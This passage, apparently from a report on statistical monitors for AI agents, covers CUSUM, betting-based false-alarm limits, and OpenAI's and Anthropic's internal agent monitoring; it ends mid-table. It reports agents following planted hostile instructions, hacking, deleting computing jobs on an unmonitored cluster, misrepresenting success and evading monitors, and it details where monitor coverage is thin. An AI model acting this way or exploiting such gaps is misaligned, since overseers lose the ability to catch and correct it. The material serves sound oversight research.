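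| Dataset | Subject | Agent | Verifier's AUC | Did the 1/α rule keep to its limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | School mathematics | Aviary | 60% | Yes |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | No |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | No |
| HotpotQA | General knowledge | Aviary | 65% | No |
| MedQA | Medicine | OctoTools | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | No |

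The 1/α rule broke its limits on four of the six datasets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. E-valuator kept to its limits on all six. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the verifier's score drops below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Relaxed 1/α rule | 41% | 84% |
| Threshold on the verifier's scores, calibrated on maxima | 12% | 36% |
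| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The first method uses the chance that a run will succeed as if it were the chance of a false alarm, a version of the base-rate fallacy. Sadhuka and colleagues show that this error remains even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate. Suppose a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. An alarm on every run below 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the first group is so much larger than the second.

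The third method has the same kind of guarantee as E-valuator but less than half its recall. Its false alarm rate was also only 12%, well below the 40% limit, perhaps because the verifier on HotpotQA was a language model that wrote its probabilities as text. Such models tend to choose round numbers, so many runs may have shared the same lowest score, and the next possible threshold would have raised the rate from 12% to above 40%. If so, part of E-valuator's advantage came from distinguishing between runs with the same lowest score.

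A false-alarm limit of 40% would be useless to most people who deploy agents. The main experiments used 1,000 of the 5,000 MATH runs for calibration, 500 to train the classifiers and 500 to set the threshold. About 57% of the runs succeeded, so roughly 285 successful runs set the threshold, which is too few for any limit below about 2.4%. The runs were also short, so the experiments did not test a 1% limit on a run of 1,000 steps. On MATH, with a limit of 30%, E-valuator caught failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods.

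The token savings are modest. On MATH, E-valuator stopped runs early and used 84% of the original 381,804 tokens while keeping 86% of the correct answers. Most competing methods needed over 98% of the tokens to do as well. But a developer who skipped 16% of the problems at random would save the same share of tokens and keep 84% of the correct answers. In the best case Sadhuka and colleagues report, E-valuator keeps up to 90% of the correct answers with 80% of the tokens, clearly more than the 80% of correct answers that random skipping would keep.

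### Simpler scores and learned rules

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues asked whether the density ratio is worth estimating. Their monitor raises an alarm when the verifier's score drops below a single threshold calibrated on whole runs. On mathematics problems and on harmful or toxic text, they compared it with two versions of E-valuator, one with the 1/α threshold and one with the threshold based on maxima.

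The 1/α version exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral-7B, a small model that got only 26% of the problems right. The version based on maxima stayed within its limits and caught about as many wrong solutions as the single threshold at the same level of confidence. The single threshold raised its alarms sooner, about halfway through a solution. But Schirmer and colleagues averaged the time to an alarm only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late will look slower.

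These results seem to contradict the HotpotQA table, where a calibrated threshold on the raw scores did badly. The difference may be due to the verifiers. Schirmer and colleagues used a specialised model to grade each mathematical step, and when one score is decisive, combining several adds little. Their results on harmful text fit this explanation. The single threshold did best where the verifier had been trained for that exact task and caught nearly all the harmful text, while E-valuator did best on conversations scored by a general-purpose safety classifier. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the specialised grader gave a recall above 90%, while the model's own confidence, which needs no separate verifier, gave about 50%.

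Schirmer and colleagues can also calibrate on unsafe runs, which guarantees a maximum miss rate but sets no limit on the false-alarm rate. They present this as something E-valuator cannot do, though Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses would let E-valuator control misses. With either method, a developer can choose one of the two error rates, and the quality of the verifier then determines the other.

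In November 2026, Chen and colleagues replaced the verifier with simple rules learned from past runs. The rules fire on events such as repeated failed actions and tool errors, and a bettor gains when they fire on more steps than expected. With the learned settings, the bettor's wealth grows by about 6.6% on each step where a rule fires and shrinks by about 23% on each step where none does. They tested the monitor on SWE-bench Lite software repair tasks, using Ministral 3 8B, a small model that solved only 22 of the 120 test tasks.

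The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and three of the 22 successful ones, the false-alarm rate of 13.64% mentioned earlier. It saved 34% of the tokens and kept 86% of the successes, a much better tradeoff than E-valuator's on MATH, though failures were far more common here. In one false alarm, the agent had to change the default permissions on uploaded files. It made the change at step 19, but rules kept firing on every step, partly because of tool errors near the start. At step 73 the bettor's wealth reached 102.6, just above the threshold of 100, and the monitor stopped the run. A failing run whose agent kept retrying an impossible edit produced exactly the same evidence.

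The target false-alarm limit was roughly 11%, plus an allowance for errors in learning the rules. The threshold of 100 accounts for 1%, and the other 10% is there because Chen and colleagues allow up to 10% of successful runs in their training data to trigger the rules more often than the bettor's reference rate. Three false alarms in 22 runs are consistent with that target, but also with any true rate from about 3% to 35%.

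### When the guarantee fails

The 1/α threshold holds for runs of any length, but only if the density ratio is correct. A threshold based on maxima doesn't need a correct ratio, but it holds only for runs like those in the calibration set, so it can fail when agents start to work for longer. Suppose a developer calibrates such a threshold on 100-step runs to give false alarms in 1% of them. If false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate, the same threshold gives false alarms in 9.6% of 1,000-step runs and 63% of 10,000-step runs.

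E-valuator has another problem with longer runs. It trains one classifier for each step, up to the greatest length for which the training data include both successes and failures, and reuses the last classifier after that. Sadhuka and colleagues don't specify which scores this classifier should use on the later steps. If it keeps using the earliest scores, the evidence stops changing and the monitor can't detect anything new. If it uses the latest ones, each extra step adds a chance of a false alarm that the calibration didn't measure.

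Including some long runs in the calibration set helps, but the guarantee then applies to the average over all runs. Suppose 90% of runs have 25 steps and 10% have 1,000. If false alarms occur at a steady rate per step and affect 1% of all runs, they affect about 0.2% of the short runs and 8% of the long ones. A developer who cares about long runs should calibrate them separately, which means collecting another 299 long runs.

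A change in the mix of tasks can do as much damage. Gao used 100 harmless cases to calibrate a monitor that predicts whether an agent will obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The threshold should have given false alarms in fewer than 10% of new cases, but on the test tasks it gave them in 14 of 75, or 18.7%. Gao calculates that this would happen about once in 570 times if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so they almost certainly didn't. Claude Code's false-alarm rate differed even more between Anthropic's own traffic and the requests that Ji and colleagues designed.

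The density ratio can also be wrong, and the effect on the false-alarm rate at the 1/α threshold depends on the size of the error. The bettor in the numerical example assumed that 10% of steps look suspicious in a harmless run. If the true share is 12%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2.5%, instead of the intended 1%. If it is 20%, the bound rises to about 45%. Above roughly 23%, the bettor's wealth tends to grow even in harmless runs, so every harmless run that goes on long enough ends in a false alarm.

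*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) replayed two betting-based detectors on 405 clean streams of data from models that keep adapting to their inputs. The bets were fair only if the order of the observations carried no information, but in these streams the order did carry information. Both detectors raised alarms in all 405 streams, even with the threshold at 100,000. Raising the threshold therefore cannot be relied on to prevent false alarms when the bets are unfair.

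With a threshold based on maxima, errors in the ratio reduce recall instead. Sadhuka and colleagues found that replacing logistic regression with another kind of classifier made almost no difference on MATH. E-valuator also stayed within its false-alarm limits with only 100 calibration runs, though the results varied more. For agents whose tasks change slowly, the threshold based on maxima is the safer choice, provided the developer recalibrates whenever the agent, the verifier or the typical length of a run changes.

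### Dividing the budget among steps

The older way to limit false alarms over a whole run is to give each step a share of the budget, such as the rate of α/T described earlier. Equal shares like these require the developer to know the length T in advance. Shares of α/(t(t + 1)) at step t don't, because they add up to α over an endless run. The two schemes give very different results in the idealised model used earlier, in which harmful steps score 3 units higher than harmless ones on average. For a 1% limit:

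| Step | Equal share, for 1,000 steps | Recall | Shrinking share | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 200 | 66% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 11,000 | 23% |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 1 million | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 100 million | Under 0.5% |

If later steps get ever smaller shares of the false-alarm budget, the monitor detects almost nothing late in the run, when an agent may have more access and less supervision. Dividing the budget by risk makes more sense. If only 20 of the 1,000 steps can do serious damage, and the developer can identify them in advance, each can have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,000, which raises recall on those steps from 10% to 39%. The monitor would raise no alarms at the other 980 steps, so this is safe only if they are harmless.

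These schemes judge each step separately, so they ignore weak evidence that builds up over many steps. E-valuator uses that evidence, but a single blatant act may not move its ratio enough to raise an alarm. A developer who wants to catch both kinds of harm can split the bettor's initial unit instead of splitting α. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the average of several e-processes is also an e-process, even if they all use the same data. The developer could give half a unit to a bettor who looks for gradual failure and half to one who looks for a single extreme action, and raise an alarm when their combined wealth reaches 100. In the worst case, one of them has to multiply its stake by 200 instead of 100, which would delay the bettor in the numerical example by about two steps. The developer can also reserve part of the unit for bettors who start later, in case the harm starts later.

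## Monitors for a change that can begin at any step

An agent may work properly for thousands of steps and then go wrong, perhaps because it misreads an error message or follows a hostile instruction on a web page. A test that starts betting at step one is slow to detect such a change. The bettor in the earlier example quadruples their wealth when a step looks suspicious and loses a third of it when it doesn't. In a harmless run, the natural logarithm of this wealth falls by about 0.23 per step on average, so after 1,000 harmless steps the wealth is around 10^−98. If the agent then turns harmful, the bettor needs roughly 740 harmful steps to reach the threshold of 100, compared with 15 if the agent had been harmful from the start.

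### Page's CUSUM procedure

Factories have the same difficulty with machines that make good parts for weeks and then slip out of adjustment. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a simple remedy called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, whose history Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) tell in *Beyond boundaries*. It keeps a running total of the evidence and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

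W_n = max(W_{n−1} + ℓ_n, 0), starting from W_0 = 0.

Here ℓ_n is the evidence from step n. It is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the observation if the agent has gone wrong divided by its probability if it hasn't. In the betting example, a suspicious step adds log 4, or 1.39, and any other step subtracts 0.41. The monitor raises an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold, which is log 100, or 4.61, in this run:

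| Step | Agent's behaviour | Looks suspicious? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | No | 0 |
| 2 | Harmless | Yes | 1.39 |
| 3 | Harmless | No | 0.98 |
| 4 | Harmless | No | 0.58 |
| 5 | Harmless | No | 0.17 |
| 6 | Harmless | No | 0 |
| 7 | Harmful | Yes | 1.39 |
| 8 | Harmful | No | 0.98 |
| 9 | Harmful | Yes | 2.37 |
| 10 | Harmful | Yes | 3.75 |
| 11 | Harmful | No | 3.35 |
| 12 | Harmful | Yes | 4.73 (alarm) |

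Without the reset, the bettor would have only about 60 units at step 12, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. The gap widens with every harmless step, whereas the CUSUM total is never below zero when the harm begins. W_n is also the highest total possible if the starting step were chosen in hindsight, so the monitor tests every possible starting step while storing a single number.

Resetting the total is like giving the bettor a new unit of money whenever their wealth drops below 1. The game is then no longer fair, so Ville's inequality doesn't limit the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches a high threshold. With enough resets, the total will cross any fixed threshold even if the agent never does anything wrong.

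### Average run length and detection delay

Since a false alarm will come eventually, Page measured the average run length to a false alarm, which is the mean number of steps before an alarm if the agent never goes wrong. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the harm and the alarm. Raising the threshold increases both. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with a small shift that begins at step 500. With a threshold of 2, the monitor detects the shift after 60 steps, but with a threshold of 1, it raises a false alarm at step 112.

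Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out the best possible tradeoff. He judged each procedure by its average delay under the least favourable starting step and history. Let I be the average evidence per step once the agent has gone wrong, and suppose the average run length must be at least γ. A CUSUM with threshold log γ meets this requirement, with a worst-case delay of about

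log γ / I.

For large γ, no other procedure can do noticeably better than CUSUM by Lorden's criterion. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion for any γ, provided its threshold gives an average run length of exactly γ.

To see why a threshold of log γ is high enough, imagine a new bettor starting at every step. In a harmless run, each bettor has at most a 1/γ chance of ever multiplying their stake by γ. Bettors who will succeed therefore start at most once every γ steps on average, and the first false alarm can't occur until one of them has started.

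In the numerical example, I is 0.31. The threshold of log 100 guarantees an average run length of only 100 steps between false alarms, which is far too short for a long agent run. Raising the guarantee ten-thousandfold, to a million steps, requires a threshold of 13.8 and roughly triples the delay, from about 15 steps to 44.

### The logarithmic cost of an unknown start

A developer whose agent runs for T steps usually wants to limit the chance of a false alarm during the run, rather than the average time to the first one. If one imaginary bettor starts at each of the T steps, each has at most an α/T chance of ever multiplying their stake by T/α in a harmless run. By the union bound, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most α, so a CUSUM threshold of log(T/α) keeps the per-trajectory false-alarm rate within α. If the developer knew when the harm would start, one bettor would be enough,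 and the threshold would be log(1/α).

The delay is about the threshold divided by I:

delay ≈ (log(1/α) + log T) / I.

The second term is the cost of not knowing when the harm will start. Evidence measured in natural logarithms comes in units called nats. Suppose the signal is weak, at 0.1 nats per harmful step, so that each such step multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.1. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the delays are:

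| What the developer knows | Threshold in nats | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| The harm can only start at one known step | 4.6 | 46 |
| It can start anywhere in 1,000 steps | 11.5 | 115 |
| It can start anywhere in 10,000 steps | 13.8 | 138 |
| It can start anywhere in 100,000 steps | 16.1 | 161 |

Every tenfold increase in run length adds 23 steps to the delay. Longer runs weaken this kind of monitor much less than one that judges steps separately, whose recall on a harmful step fell from 75% to 10% as runs grew from one step to 1,000.

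Some growth in delay with run length is unavoidable, as Huang and Veeravalli (2025) prove in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*. If a run is divided into windows of length d, the permitted delay, the false alarm budget has to cover all T/d windows, so at least one window gets no more than about αd/T. If the harm starts at the beginning of that window, the monitor must detect it before the window ends while almost never raising a false alarm there, which takes evidence that grows with log T. For normally distributed scores, their lower bound on the delay is about half the delay in the formula above, and they think the true minimum is higher. In their simulations of runs from 5,000 to 100,000 steps, the delay rose linearly with log T.

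They measure delay by a limit that the detector rarely exceeds, which is more useful for safety than an average. With normally distributed scores, 0.1 nats per step and a run of 1,000 steps, the average delay is 115 steps, but one harmful change in a hundred would go undetected for more than about 270 steps.

The developer may not know T either. *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) handles this case with a threshold that rises during the run. One version sets the threshold at step n to log(1.64n²/α), which gives later starting steps ever smaller shares of the budget and keeps the chance of a false alarm below α however long the run lasts. Shrinking shares left a monitor of single steps almost unable to detect anything late in the run, but here they only delay detection. At step 1,000 the threshold is 18.9 nats, so the delay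 is about 189 steps, compared with 115 for a developer who knew the run would end at that step.

These calculations also assume that the steps are independent and that the score distributions before and after the change are known. The 2025 paper includes a test that requires neither distribution, only a limit on how widely the scores vary. Its guaranteed threshold at step 1,000 is about 64 nats, so a signal of 0.1 nats per step would take at least 640 harmful steps to reach it. This threshold is probably much higher than necessary. Still, not knowing how the scores of harmful steps are distributed could easily delay detection more than not knowing when those steps begin.

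### Harm that takes only one step

If an agent deletes a database with one command, an alarm one step later is too late. CUSUM can't help here, because its advantage comes from combining evidence from several harmful steps.

The idealised model used earlier, in which harmful steps score 3 units higher than harmless ones on average, shows where the advantage begins. Each harmful step provides 4.5 nats on average. With a run of 1,000 steps and a 1% limit, the CUSUM threshold is 11.5 nats, so the two approaches compare as follows:

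| Harmful steps so far | Chance that a threshold on single steps has caught one | Chance that CUSUM has raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 28% |
| 3 | 27% | 65% |
| 5 | 41% | 95% |
| 10 | 65% | Over 99.9% |

For a single harmful step, CUSUM does worse, because its threshold also has to prevent false alarms from evidence that builds up over several harmless steps. The threshold of log(T/α) is somewhat higher than necessary, and careful tuning would narrow the gap but not reverse the result. Xie and colleagues note that, for a given false-alarm rate, the older Shewhart chart, which judges each observation by itself, gives the best chance of detecting a change on the step it occurs.

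As with the two bettors earlier, a developer can split the budget between both kinds of monitor. Halving CUSUM's share adds only seven steps to the delay, even at 0.1 nats per step. CUSUM may also prevent an irreversible action, but only if the agent's preparation looks different from ordinary work. For example, if an agent spends 50 steps collecting passwords before using one, CUSUM could raise an alarm during those steps.

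### Runs with no planned end

Some agents, such as one that answers a company's support requests indefinitely, have no final step. For these, a CUSUM with any fixed threshold will eventually raise a false alarm, however long its average run length. A stretch of harmless steps always has some small chance of looking bad enough to push the total from zero past the threshold. This chance recurs for as long as the agent runs, so the probability of having had no false alarm shrinks towards zero.

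When the threshold is high, the waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential, and the chance of one within t steps is about 1 − e^(−t/γ). The agent that ran a small app company made 1,129 tool calls a day. If its monitor has an average run length γ of 30 days, or about 34,000 calls, the chance of a false alarm is 3% on the first day, 63% within 30 days and 95% within 90.

A rising threshold would keep the total chance of a false alarm below 1% forever, but the monitor would react ever more slowly. Harm in the agent's second year is as urgent as harm in its first, so it makes more sense to accept false alarms at a steady rate, and to reset the monitor and continue after each one. As *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains, the average run length then becomes the mean time between false alarms. The developer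 can state the budget as, for example, one false alarm a month.

At 0.1 nats per step, one false alarm every 30 days requires a threshold of 10.4 nats for this agent. The average detection delay is 104 steps, or 2.2 hours at its pace. If a company runs 100 such agents and wants one false alarm a month from all of them together, each agent's false alarm budget must be a hundred times stricter. The threshold rises to 15.0 nats, and the average delay grows by only an hour, to 150 steps or 3.2 hours.

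A monitor can keep its average false alarm rate low and still raise many false alarms in one week. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes an alternative, which is to limit the worst-case chance of a false alarm within any window of a given length. According to the paper, the average run length is acceptable when observations are independent and follow one distribution. An agent's steps depend on each other and its tasks vary, so limiting the chance of a false alarm in any one week would protect reviewers better than limiting the monthly average.

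Harmless behaviour also changes over a long enough time. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring deployed language models with this kind of change detection. The causes of change Xie lists include model updates, new users and new sources of information. CUSUM detects a change whether or not it is harmful, so it may raise an alarm after a model update. If the operator only resets the total, CUSUM will soon raise another. Someone has to check the new behaviour and, if it is harmless, recalibrate the monitor. A budget based on the old behaviour doesn't include these alarms.

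### A monitor that accumulates surprise

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, August 2026) applies CUSUM to agents. The monitor looks for runs in which the agent gets stuck in a loop, drifts from its goal, hits a series of tool errors or takes in corrupted data. Because it learns only from healthy runs, it has no model of failure and can't compute a likelihood ratio, so it accumulates surprise instead.

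At each step, the basic version records 43 numbers in three groups. The first 32 summarise the text of the step, four describe how uncertain the model was about the words it produced, and seven cover the type of action, the time taken, the length of the output and any error. A small network trained on healthy runs predicts the numbers for the next step. The surprise q_t is the squared difference between prediction and observation, scaled by the usual size of the errors. For each group, the monitor then keeps a running total:

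S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z(q_t) − κ),

where z(q_t) is the surprise on a standardised scale. The constant κ is an allowance for ordinary surprise, so that only a persistent excess builds up. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest of the three totals exceeds a threshold. Keeping the totals separate stops a change in the four uncertainty numbers from getting lost among the other 39.

Dubey sets the threshold by the method of maxima, limiting false alarms to a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%. As with E-valuator, developers have to recalibrate on longer runs if their agents start to work for longer. The formula log(T/α) can't replace recalibration, because the totals aren't measured in nats.

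Dubey tested the monitors on 2,823 runs by agents based on four language models. In 1,002 runs with an injected failure, the CUSUM monitor caught 645 (64%), while a simpler detector with no long-term memory caught 429 (43%). As the theory predicts, the advantage grew with the number of steps remaining after the failure began. It was nine percentage points with at most three steps remaining, 14 with four to eight, and 40 with nine or more.

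The results on AFTraj-2K, a set of agent runs collected by other researchers, were much worse. With a 5% false alarm budget, the monitor caught 4.8% of the 771 failed runs, no better than raising alarms on 5% of runs at random. It caught 51% of the 53 runs that continued for at least nine steps after the failure, but none of the 61% that ended within three steps of it.

Dubey gives examples of the delay instead of an average. In the plotted runs, the alarm came one step after the injected failure for each of four kinds of failure. These are favourable cases, in which the total rose by orders of magnitude. In a separate simulation with artificial signals, the monitor caught 71% of failures and raised false alarms in 4.4% of healthy runs. Its alarms had an average lead of 4.6 steps.

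Every surprise-based monitor in the study missed slow goal drift, even though CUSUM is supposed to be good at detecting small, persistent shifts. When an agent drifts slowly, each step is easy to predict from the steps just before it, so little surprise accumulates. In Lorden's formula, I is then close to zero, and the detection delay becomes longer than the run.

The monitor also did not reliably stay within its false-alarm limit. In one comparison, it caught 54% of failures but raised false alarms in 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. The false-alarm rate was 36% in a test where the model's output was more random, and 75% when Dubey calibrated the monitor on one company's model and used it on another's.

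Simple checks did better on tasks with a verifiable answer. One recalculates the agent's reported total from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every required call. On 120 new runs, these checks together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 successful runs. By the rule of three, this supports a false-alarm rate of at most about 5%. The checks need no threshold, so they don't have to be recalibrated for a new model, but they can't detect an agent that gets the right answer by forbidden means.

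### Limiting excess harm when behaviour can keep changing

CUSUM theory assumes that behaviour changes once and then stays changed, but an agent under an attacker's influence might behave differently from one task to the next. Singh (October 2026) proved a limit on harm that holds for any pattern of behaviour, even if the attacker can see the monitor's current score, in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

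The unit is a task, which either ends in a harmful event, such as a security violation, or doesn't. The developer chooses a number of tasks H and a reference rate p₀ for harmful events. The monitor tracks the average wealth of H bettors, each betting on a different event rate above p₀. When this average reaches 1/α, the operator permanently stops the agent.

The chance of a false alarm over all H tasks is at most α if an unattacked agent's chance of a harmful event on the next task never exceeds p₀, whatever happened on earlier tasks. The tasks don't have to be independent, but the bound may not hold if a batch of unusually difficult tasks pushes the chance of harm above p₀ for a while. The monitor also needs a trustworthy record of which tasks ended in harm.

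Suppose the agent has completed n tasks, with K harmful events, when it is stopped or reaches the end. For H of at least 8, the excess over the reference rate satisfies

K − p₀n ≤ √(½H(log(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

With a reference rate of 20% and α at 1%, the bound gives:

| Planned tasks | Events at the reference rate | Maximum excess events | Excess as a share of planned tasks |
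|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 24 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 273 | 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 926 | 0.9% |

A tenfold increase in the number of tasks raises the permitted excess about 3.4 times. The excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks because the chance variation in the number of events in a harmless deployment grows at that rate. A monitor that reacted to a smaller excess would raise too many false alarms.

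The bound covers only events above the reference rate. If p₀ is 20% but an unattacked agent would cause harm on 15% of tasks, an attacker could add 500 events over 10,000 tasks without exceeding the reference rate. The number of events an attacker can add this way grows in proportion to H, so on long deployments an accurate reference rate matters more than the square-root term.

For serious harm, p₀ has to be tiny, which makes the formula very loose. With p₀ at 0.1% and 1,000 tasks, it allows an excess of 362 events, but calculating the bettors' wealth directly shows that the monitor would stop the agent by the eighth event. Eight events would still be far too many if each were a deleted database.

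Singh also tested the monitor on simulated banking tasks, against an attacker who knew its rule and could see its score. Over 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, the monitor stopped the agent in 45 and cut average security violations per deployment from 12.0 to 3.8. Part of this reduction came from the agent completing only 12.2 tasks on average. Violations per completed task fell from 50% to 31%. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 deployments without attacks, which by the rule of three supports a false-alarm rate of at most about 6%.

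## Internal agent monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic: fitting alarms to the number of reviewers

In the designs described so far, a developer chooses a false-alarm limit and calculates the threshold from it. When people have to read the alarms, the limit depends largely on how many they have time to read. A team that can read 50 transcripts a week can't keep up with a monitor that sends it 5,000. OpenAI and Anthropic both have teams that review alarms. Each company uses its own agents for research and engineering, and has other models check what the agents do. Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning it examines actions after the agent has taken them.

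Both companies have a lot of agent work to monitor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

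### OpenAI: about 1,000 alerts in five months

In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and chain of thought (the reasoning the agent writes out before acting). It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mostly from custom or local setups.

The monitor grades its findings by severity, and people review the more serious ones. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that the monitor reads a conversation within about 30 minutes, and that staff then have another 30 minutes to dismiss the alarm or pause the agent.

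The technology news site SecurityBrief reported that the system checked tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Many of the 1,000 came from staff testing the system.

That is about 46 alerts a week. "Tens of millions" could mean 10 to 100 million, so between one trajectory in 10,000 and one in 100,000 raised a moderate alert. The count includes real problems and planned tests as well as false alarms, so the false-alarm rate at this level must be lower than this.

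### Anthropic: 100,000 flags and 50 reviews a week

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the company's 186-page report of the same name, which covers events up to 15 July. Two monitors scan Anthropic's internal traffic. One receives only the model's output, while the other also receives the prompt, which in an agent's run normally contains the earlier steps.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share checked |
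|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage then removes false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week to Anthropic's AI control researchers, who work on containing models that may not be trustworthy. Models also summarise the flagged material before people read it. According to Anthropic's risk report, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, human review almost always happens within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed.

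A monitor that checks 25% of calls may read more than 25% of the harmful ones. If Anthropic picks calls at random and each prompt contains the whole history, the monitor also reads a harmful call whenever it checks a later one. With ten impactful calls left in the run, counting the harmful one, the chance that it reads the harmful call is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. Long runs are easier to monitor in this respect. If the monitor checks only 0.2% of calls, though, the chance is 2% with ten calls left and 86% with 1,000.

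*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of misalignment risk all happened in traffic checked at a rate of only 0.2%. In another incident, an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. No monitor covered that agent, and Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, so the table is probably out of date.

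Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts go into this pipeline, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate 50 to 100 million a week. They base this on the monitors flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. The flag rate comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes agent oversight as one of three things AI companies should measure publicly. The rate covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

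### Why the two companies' figures are hard to compare

Human reviewers seem to look at nearly the same number of cases at both companies, 46 a week at OpenAI and 50 at Anthropic. Yet Anthropic's monitors handle between ten and 200 times as many items a week as OpenAI's. Some of that gap may be real, since the OpenAI figures are about half a year older and the use of agents has grown quickly. Much of it could come from differences in what each company counts.

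Anthropic's transcripts appear to be short. If 30,000 agents work around the clock, they put in about 5 million hours a week. With 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each would cover three to six minutes, or about 8 to 15 tool calls at the pace in the logs of Zhu and colleagues. This estimate is rough because the agent and transcript counts may not cover the same agents. But it suggests that a transcript is often a single request or a sub-agent's share of the work, and that a run of 1,000 steps would appear as many transcripts. If the 50 "trajectories" people review are whole runs, they may contain thousands of transcripts, and people see a larger share of the activity than the estimate by Pistillo and colleagues implies.

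The companies also count alarms at different stages. Anthropic's 100,000 covers everything its first monitors marked as potentially harmful, while OpenAI's 1,000 covers only alerts that had reached a certain severity. Comparing these figures would make OpenAI's monitor appear to raise at most a tenth as many alarms per item, even if the two systems behaved identically.

Flag rates also depend heavily on the definition of harm. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitors in about 2% of sessions each. A monitor that flagged either behaviour at that rate in Anthropic's traffic would raise one to two million alarms a week, all of which could be correct.

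### From fifty reviews to a per-step rate

Suppose people can review C runs a week, and agents complete N runs of T steps each. If every alarm goes to a person, the number of alarms, NTp, must not exceed C. The highest permitted rate per step is therefore

p = C / (NT).

Fifty reviews for 50 to 100 million transcripts allow at most one escalation per million transcripts, or one per two million at the higher volume. If each transcript were a run of 1,000 steps, that would be one per one to two billion steps. The rate shrinks in proportion as runs get longer or more numerous:

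| Runs per week | Steps per run | Highest rate of escalation per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 50 million | 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 50 million | 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 500 million | 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

Anthropic's agents almost certainly don't take that many steps today. At 150 calls an hour, 30,000 agents make about 750 million calls a week, so the false-alarm rate can be at most about 1 in 15 million per call. No monitor described so far comes close to this by itself. Claude Code's classifier, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, would raise about 3 million false alarms a week on the same traffic.

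Doing the same work in fewer, longer runs leaves NT unchanged, but C may fall because longer transcripts take longer to read. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read. A budget set in reviewer-hours, rather than as 50 reviews a week, would account for this.

Anthropic's researchers may be able to review more than fifty transcripts a week, since that figure could reflect how many the filters let through. Even at ten times that number, people would see no more than one transcript in 100,000.

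### What the later filters cost

The first monitors can be much looser than these limits because later filters discard most of what they flag. To get from 100,000 flags to 50 reviews, the filters have to drop 1,999 of every 2,000. Almost all of the flagged runs are presumably harmless, since real harm is so rare. But if the filters drop a harmful run, it is missed even though the first monitor flagged it.

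The recall of the whole pipeline is the product of each stage's recall on the harmful runs that reach it. In this example the percentages are invented, except that the last borrows the 83% accuracy Moosmann and colleagues measured among security staff:

| Stage | Share of harmful runs it passes on | Remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
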